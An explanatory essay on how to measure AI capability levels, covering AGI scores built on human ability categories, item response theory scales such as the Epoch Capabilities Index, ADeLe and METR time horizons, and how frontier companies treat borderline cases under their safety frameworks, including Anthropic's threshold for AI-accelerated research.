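The grades separate AlphaGo from the Waymo car, though both would probably count as narrow under a simple split between narrow and general AI. But assigning the grades still requires tests and a cut score. As a rough illustration, the ten abilities in the AGI score can be treated as domains. If success means scoring at least five points out of ten, GPT-5 succeeds in five domains and stays at G.3. If four points are enough, it succeeds in eight and moves up to G.4.

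Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes a minimum for every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or tool use. The condition for reaching level ℓ is

F_f ≥ θ_(f,ℓ) for every family f

where F_f is the system's *worst* result on any of the sets of tests for that family, and θ_(f,ℓ) is the minimum for that family at that level. The result also has to hold up when testers change the tests or their surroundings somewhat. The levels run from AAI-0, for narrow systems that need supervision at every step, to AAI-4, for systems that keep improving themselves across many kinds of task. The proposal is purely theoretical. Chojecki gives no numbers for the minimums and doesn't place any system.

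Requiring a minimum score in every family prevents a system that can't retain new information from reaching a high level just because it is good at mathematics. However, a rule based on the worst result is unfair to thoroughly tested systems, because each additional set of tests can lower a system's result but never raise it. Developers therefore do best by running as few tests as possible, and the rule only works if they all have to run the same ones.

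Strict minimums also multiply the effect of measurement errors. Suppose a system qualifies in all ten abilities, but each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing it. If the errors are independent, the system passes all ten only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Averaging the scores would cancel out many of the errors.

Few people would pass such a rule either. Burnell and colleagues describe, among other examples, an imaginary system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. If people's abilities follow normal curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, about one in a thousand would be. Being at least median in everything is therefore a much higher standard than being as capable as a typical person. Using a low minimum for each ability, together with an average, seems a better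 way to catch serious gaps without demanding a balance that most people lack.

### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and the abilities of machines may divide up differently. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but zero for recognizing letters, which the paper tests with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". That combination would be very strange in a person, but GPT-4 shows it because language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters.

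Burnell and colleagues concede much of this objection. They think that some aspects of human thinking probably won't matter for AI, and that AI systems will probably have abilities that people don't. For example, language models take in text directly, while people have to see or feel it. The researchers admit that this makes it unclear how reading text should count toward AGI, and they decide that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

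Their main reply is that they measure what a system can accomplish, not how it does it. This is a good answer if the goal is to compare AI with people. If a level means "can do what a skilled adult can do", human abilities are the right checklist, even if a machine does the same things in a different way.

This answer is weaker if people want to use the level to predict what a system will do at work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking human test results to professional success, but zxsimon points out that little such evidence exists for language models. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in general, but GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and zero with sound. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

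The two frameworks also disagree about which human categories to keep. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, including a point for moving a mouse pointer quickly. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they would still measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues follow human psychology in separating working memory from long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues consider that division specific to the human brain and ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

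The difference over memory could affect GPT-5's most important score, its zero for long-term memory. Developers often compensate for a model's poor long-term memory by feeding it long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides the weakness and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated information. A tester who cares only about what the system accomplishes might give some credit for it. GPT-5's score would then rise slightly above zero, and every rule that depends on the weakest ability would give a different result.

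### Whether equal weights are arbitrary

Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability ten points to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The weights also depend on how the list divides abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* explains that a list of CHC abilities by McGrew treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. The AGI score counts them as two, so together they make up a fifth of the total. If they counted as one ability, GPT-5's average would rise from 57 to 61 percent.

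Decisions about what to include can matter far more. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory to measure generality, but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A system with no body would get 50 percent even with perfect scores in every other ability. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, so the same system could score 100 percent and count as AGI. No statistical method can settle this, because the two papers define general intelligence differently.

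Once people agree on the abilities, moderate changes in the weights have fairly small effects. Doubling the weight of any one ability would leave GPT-5's total between 52 and 61 percent. Its lead over GPT-4 doesn't depend on the weights, because it scores at least as high on every ability. The objection is therefore a reason not to read "57 percent" as an exact distance to AGI, but the scores can still be used to compare these two models. Even arbitrary weights have some value if people agree on them in advance, because nobody can then choose weights that favor their own system.

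### Leaked tests

Test questions can leak into training data by accident, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some companies also deliberately train on material that closely resembles the tests. They advise graders to rephrase questions or write similar new ones and check whether the system still succeeds. This catches simple memorization, but it means each grader uses a slightly different test.

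Burnell and colleagues prefer to keep the questions private. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI tests, similarly holds back some of its game-like environments so that systems can't memorize them, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these two models, among the leading ones of spring 2026, scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent on a semi-private set, so what they had learned from public material was clearly not enough to do well.

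Hidden questions stop a developer from training on the answers, but the developer can still train on similar questions. A model that has practised on hundreds of similar games may do well on a hidden one without being much better at exploring unfamiliar situations. This is a good reason to require several test formats for each faculty, as Burnell and colleagues do, since preparing for all of them would be harder.

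Keeping test questions private also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't examine the questions to see whether they measure the right thing, so they have to trust whoever checked them. Independent checking is especially important here because Google DeepMind has a stake in the results. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to the company's servers, so they become less private with use. Testers then have to write new questions of equal difficulty, or the scores are no longer comparable.

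## The view that systems and tasks should share one measuring scale

Some AI researchers want to place AI systems and tasks on one scale. A benchmark score depends on the questions as much as on the system, so these researchers think no single benchmark should decide a system's level. On a shared scale, a system's place should stay about the same whichever tasks it took. School exam boards can make a similar adjustment when one year's questions are harder than another's, by estimating the difficulty and allowing for it in the marks.

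### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The usual tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. A common version uses this formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P(correct) is the probability that the test-taker answers the question correctly.
- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, in the same units as θ.
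- a is the question's slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success rises with ability.
- exp is the exponential function.

People call it the two-parameter model because each question has two numbers, its slope (a) and its difficulty (b). A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, whatever the slope.

Suppose a system has an ability of 1 and faces a question with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 2. Its chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88 percent. If the difficulty were 2 instead, the chance would fall to 12 percent. With a slope of only 0.5, the two chances would be 62 and 38 percent, so a right or wrong answer would be much weaker evidence of the system's ability.

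Researchers estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes by using software to find the values that best fit a table of which systems got which tasks right.

### Linking tests that different systems took

The table can have gaps, as long as some systems took more than one test. Here is a small example in which both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and we treat a benchmark's score as the probability of success.

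| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| System X | 73% | 50% |
| System Y | not tested | 73% |

System X scored 50 percent on B, so its ability equals B's difficulty. It scored 73 percent on A, which corresponds to a lead of one unit, so B is one unit harder than A. System Y is one unit above B and therefore two units above A. It should score about 88 percent on A, although nobody has tested it there.

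Questions that appear in two tests can put both tests on one scale, just as systems that take both tests can. Testers who replace most of a private test can keep some old questions and use them to work out how hard the new ones are.

The calculation assumes that System X is equally able on both benchmarks. Suppose that A had leaked into System X's training data, and that without the leak the system would have scored 50 percent on A, as it did on B. The benchmarks would then be equally hard, but B would look one unit harder. Every system tested only on B would be rated one unit too high relative to every system tested only on A, even though none of them had seen the leaked questions. Linking the benchmarks through many systems reduces the error unless the leak affected most of those systems.

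The scale also has no natural zero or unit, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. In the first example, someone could multiply ability and difficulty by 10, add 100 to both, and divide the slope by 10. The system would then have an ability of 110, and the question would have a difficulty of 100 and a slope of 0.2, but the chance of success would still be 88 percent. Both sets of numbers fit any test data equally well, so somebody has to anchor the scale by choosing values for two points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale.

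### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers helped write it.

The ECI uses the formula above, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Epoch AI anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two values are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other system's margin is the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

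Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates systems well when their ability is near its difficulty, but systems far above that level all score near 100 percent and those far below it all score near 0. Epoch AI therefore includes a system only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. It can compare systems released years apart by combining easy and hard benchmarks, although few single benchmarks stay useful for that long.

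This is an advantage over scoring systems on one benchmark. However, Epoch AI refits the whole ECI scale when new results arrive, so a system's value can shift slightly without a retest. A system close to a cut score could change level as a result.

Epoch AI also considers the scale linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. However, this follows from the choice of formula. A differently shaped curve could change the gaps between systems while keeping them in much the same order, so the order is more trustworthy than the gaps.

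Two scales with the same name and formula don't necessarily match. According to a summary page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the ECI for internal use, with about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Too few results connect these private benchmarks to the public ones for Anthropic's scores to be directly comparable with Epoch AI's, so a regulator could not apply a threshold from one index to the other.

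### ADeLe: rating what each question demands

The ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how AI systems perform on it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate each question's difficulty from its content. Their collection of rated questions, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales instead of one, and each scale measures a system's ability and a question's demand in the same units.

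The method has five steps.

1. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more of any ability. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to "5+", with three example questions per level.
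2. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. This produced 289,944 ratings.
3. The researchers ran 15 language models on the questions.
4. For each scale, they grouped the questions by level and left out those that were more demanding on some other scale. They then fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level.
5. They read off the demand level at which the model would succeed half the time. That level is its ability.

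A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Failing it therefore counts against a model's social understanding, not its arithmetic.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. It answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 question would have lowered that figure to below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not have changed. Adding other AI systems to the study would not change its ability either, whereas the ECI estimates every system jointly.

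Zhou and colleagues illustrate the profiles with a system whose abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The system will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. An assessor who averaged the numbers would expect it to succeed, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

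### How well the ADeLe ratings work

The method depends on GPT-4o's ratings, so the researchers compared them with ratings from five people. The people agreed fairly well with one another, averaging 0.83 on an index (r_WG) where 0.7 usually counts as good. They then settled their differences in a structured discussion, and GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86.

The paper calls the 0.86 r_WG in one passage and a Spearman correlation in another, so it is unclear what the figure measures. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the ratings, so GPT-4o could rate every question one level too high and still score a perfect 1. That error would raise every system's apparent ability by one level, which would not affect comparisons between systems but would mislead anyone who reads "level 4" as the rubric describes it.

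A more practical test is whether the ratings predict which questions a model gets right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They then took random pairs of questions, one that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and reported the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. A predictor that chose at random would score 0.5.

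| Questions used for the test | Right answers told from wrong ones | Typical error in the predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

These are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but somewhat worse on new ones (0.79). So the ratings seem to capture something that carries over to new tasks, and people can read them, unlike the fine-tuned model's internal calculations. But the predictors had thousands of each model's answers to learn from, so the results are weaker evidence of how well someone could predict success just by comparing two profiles, as in the example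 with four abilities.

On new benchmarks, predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this to a lack of very hard questions. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, and much stronger models have come out since, so ADeLe's first version would probably be poor at distinguishing today's leading systems. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but extending them would require finding or writing questions at levels 6 and 7 and describing what those levels mean.

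### METR's time horizon

The research nonprofit METR bases its scale on the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50 percent success rate.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times and uses estimates for tasks without reliable times. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve to the results.

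Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that this is a form of item response theory. METR's curve is

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability and β is the slope. The logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty. Setting P to one half gives a time horizon of 2^(α/β). For example, a system with α = 6 and β = 1 has a horizon of 64 minutes if t is in minutes, and it would complete about 27 percent of tasks that take people 128 minutes.

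GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5 also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

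In 2026, AI systems became almost too capable for METR's tasks to measure. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and estimated the others. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact figure literally. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

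METR has since added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, AI systems usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

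The new study also includes tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests clearly useful. AI systems also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but a horizon of 27 hours doesn't describe what AI can do on those tasks.

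### Whether an hour always means the same thing

METR's scale is only as good as the link between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this link by estimating the difficulty of 228 of METR's earlier tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

Longer tasks were harder for AI overall, but tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A capability level covering horizons from 10 to 20 minutes would separate systems that hardly differed.

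Nguyen and Fithian also found that the AI systems' estimated abilities, once rescaled, nearly matched the horizons from METR's standard method, and matched them more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general software ability even where its hours and minutes are wrong. If so, the chart would still be useful for ranking systems, but human time would lose some of its appeal as a scale, because it was supposed to give the numbers a plain meaning.

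The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if the human times were all too long or too short by about as much as individual people's times differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A true horizon of 27 hours could then come out as anything from 12 to 62 hours. So METR's data are much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of the level a particular system has reached.

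### One general ability or several

The ECI and METR's method each rate a system's ability with a single number. This makes sense if systems that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others, and there is some evidence that they are. In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points on it roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, even though the ECI covers a much wider range of tasks.

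This evidence is weaker than it looks because it mostly compares older systems with newer ones. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, so a single number could predict both fairly well even though they are different traits. Similarly, developers make their systems larger and train them better in many areas at once. Comparing systems released around the same time is a better test of whether systems that are better at one task tend to be better at others.

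ADeLe gives some evidence that abilities don't all improve together. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training a model to reason step by step improved its logical and quantitative reasoning and its understanding of other minds. The result on other minds is less certain because it rests on only about 300 questions. Small reasoning models could beat larger ordinary models at reasoning and lose to them on knowledge, so no single number can correctly describe such a pair.

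METR's data show a milder version of this within software. Nguyen and Fithian added a term to their statistical model because a system's ability and a task's difficulty did not fully account for the system's results. A system's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if the time a task takes humans and a single ability level per system explained everything. Tasks that take humans equally long can differ in difficulty, which probably explains much of the gap, but some systems also seem to do unusually well or badly on particular tasks.

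Epoch AI partly deals with the problem by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A system might have a general ECI of 155 but do as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical system with an ECI of 160. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized system can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field.

Item response theory can handle several abilities too. With two, the formula becomes

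P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where d reflects the question's difficulty and each ability has its own slope. However, in this common version a high θ₁ can make up for a low θ₂, as in an ordinary average. That doesn't fit the system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2), whose strength in the third ability was no help with a question that needed the second.

A scale that works well for AI systems may also be unsuitable for people. As described in the first section, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored far above the human average on a mathematics contest and well below it on visual puzzles. If the puzzles are harder for AI systems in general, one scale can still rank those systems correctly. But many people find the puzzles easier, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. This is a serious problem for levels such as "Expert", which depend on human percentiles, because a system's ECI of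 155 doesn't help an assessor decide whether it outperforms 90 percent of skilled adults.

Even so, one general scale seems good enough for following the overall progress of AI systems.

### The tasks still matter

A shared scale can correct for a test that is too easy or too hard, but not for kinds of task that nobody included. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. In METR's follow-up research, AI systems did substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole.

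In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success for video understanding and for a broad range of economically useful tasks. A time horizon would mean little in those fields.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar complaint using figures from inside AI companies. Naam calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures for METR are estimates converted from ECI scores, so the comparison does not directly test METR's measurements. But it is a good reason not to convert a score from one scale to another and then apply it to a different kind of work.

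ADeLe handles the sampling problem better, since its ratings at least show which demands a test leaves out. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the 20 benchmarks hardly tested spatial reasoning or the understanding of other minds. They also found that a civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning required considerable ability in several other areas. Testers can use this information to look for the missing questions or discard the misleading ones before they run any system.

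### Cut scores on a continuous scale

Neither the ECI nor the time horizon is divided into levels. Item response theory doesn't determine where "Expert" begins, so someone still has to choose a threshold, such as an ECI of 155 or a horizon of 40 hours.

A rule such as "at least 70 percent on a benchmark" doesn't solve the problem, because the capability it requires depends on the benchmark. An expected score of 70 percent corresponds to an ECI of about 149 on ARC-AGI, but about 156 on WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a shallower slope. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, would therefore reach the level on ARC-AGI but not on WeirdML.

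Time horizons require a decision about reliability as well. A 50 percent success rate may be fine for a programmer who checks every result, but not for a company that wants to run the system unsupervised. METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which are shorter. It doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Cut scores on this scale are therefore hardest to support for uses that require very high reliability.

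ADeLe's levels have written descriptions, and anyone can read the questions they refer to, so a cut score such as "level 4 in logical reasoning" is easier to explain than "ECI 155", which means little on its own. However, a system with an ability of 4 succeeds on only half of the level-4 questions, and an assessor who wants one overall level has to choose a rule for combining the 18 scales.

Despite these problems, a threshold on a shared scale can outlast the test that assessors first used to set it. If a benchmark leaks or becomes too easy, a rule of "70 percent on this benchmark" becomes useless. With a shared scale, assessors could replace the questions, link the new ones to the old and keep the same threshold.

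## The view that doubtful cases should be treated as the higher level

However good a scale is, some systems will score so close to a threshold that nobody can tell which side they are on. Several AI companies attach safeguards to capability levels and have decided in advance that if tests can't settle whether a system has reached a level, they will act as though it has. The assessor then only has to determine whether the higher level can be ruled out.

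The levels in these companies' safety frameworks describe dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. Rating a model too low could leave it without necessary safeguards and contribute to a catastrophe, which is much worse than spending money on needless safeguards and annoying users with them.

### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy for catastrophic risks, paired capability thresholds with AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, which are packages of safeguards. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was designed to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. A model could stay at ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model just below a threshold was treated the same as one above it.

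When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard without having determined whether the model needed it. The concern was that the model might help people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic started preparing because it expected that a later model might soon need the standard.

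The safeguards included programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, rewards for people who find ways around them, and over 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards needed some extra computing power and might occasionally block legitimate questions. It also planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

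Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy still contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even so, readers could not see which safeguards Anthropic had decided the model did not need.

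### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in this area, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. In February 2026 it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

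Google DeepMind builds this caution into its tests. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds", so that a model should trigger a warning before it reaches a critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but sped up its work on countermeasures because a successor might.

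OpenAI's approach applies the full safeguards immediately to a model whose level is in doubt. Google's approach gives the company more time to investigate, but it works only if the alert threshold is far enough below the actual capability threshold to allow for a jump in capability between models.

### When the risk is high enough

A simple calculation gives the amount of doubt that should be enough to treat a system as being at the higher level. Let p be the probability that the system is at that level, C1 the loss from needless safeguards and C2 the loss from lacking necessary ones.

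- Treating the system as the higher level has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the safeguards are needless only if the system is not there.
- Treating it as the lower level has an expected cost of p × C2.

The first cost is smaller when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If missing safeguards are 20 times as bad as needless ones, an assessor who thinks a system is probably below the level should still treat it as above if there is at least a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8 percent) that it is.

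Ruling out a level can take a lot of testing. Suppose an assessor starts with a 30 percent probability that a system has a dangerous ability, and a test detects the ability 80 percent of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. After one test that finds nothing, the probability is still 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.70), or about 8 percent. A second independent test that also finds nothing lowers it to about 1.7 percent.

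| Cost of needless safeguards | Cost of missing safeguards | Probability above which to apply them | Clean tests needed to rule the level out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16.7% | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 3 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 |

The tests are rarely independent. If testers don't know how to get the best out of a system, they may miss the same ability four times.

C2 also depends on how well the safeguards work, because it is the harm they would have prevented minus what they would have cost. In the example with costs of 1 and 20, perfect safeguards would prevent a harm of 21. If they prevented only half of that harm, C2 would fall to 9.5 and the threshold would rise to 9.5 percent. So the rule doesn't justify every precaution against a terrible outcome, because a precaution that hardly helps has a low C2.

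### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The hardest case so far concerns AI that speeds up the development of its own successors. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think such a model is close.

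The other way is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that its AI is improving twice as fast as before, making two years' progress in one. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that the trend will lead to greater acceleration still.

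Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter about equally for finding better methods, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra puts the figure today at perhaps ten times, because the easier discoveries run out sooner.

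No benchmark measures any of this directly, and Anthropic's early evidence was thin. Its risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample and how its questions were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

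By the next risk report, in August, models scored too close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to separate them, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The public version of Anthropic's report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above 2 plausible.

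METR read the private version and calculated that one indicator in it implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

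Someone who treats doubtful cases as the higher level would not need to settle that disagreement. Researchers can think something is probably false and still give it a 30 percent chance, which is far above 4.8 percent. Anthropic's rule for Opus 4 would have led to the same result, since 1.97 is not "sufficiently far away" from 2. That rule came from an older policy and covered other dangers, but the company seems to have required less evidence to act in May 2025 than in August 2026.

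### METR's assessment

From August 12 to October 29, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people also investigated the acceleration from inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

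The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. They could not settle the question using time horizons, partly because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues report.

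Several kinds of evidence therefore had to stand in for a benchmark:

| Evidence | What it suggested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | progress 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis; 1.4 with all developers included |
| An indicator in the private August report | a factor of 1.97 | not in the public version |
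| METR's judgement of the causes | about 80 percent of the current acceleration due to AI | METR calls it substantially uncertain |
| Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff | AI makes them about 12 times as productive | people judge their own speed-up poorly |
| Anthropic's forecasts for future models | the threshold is met | the forecasts are unpublished |

The staff's estimate is close to the tenfold speed-up that Cotra calculated, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the match adds little to the case, because METR had warned in an earlier review that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys, and Cotra's figure is very uncertain.

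The capability index is the best public evidence. Reading its interval as a probability, and assuming that the logarithm of the speed-up follows a normal curve, gives a nearly 40 percent chance that the true factor is above 2. That would be enough to act on unless needless safeguards do more than about 60 percent as much harm as missing safeguards. But this estimate leaves out the uncertainty about how to analyze the data.

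The acceleration may also be real but have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because the company benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

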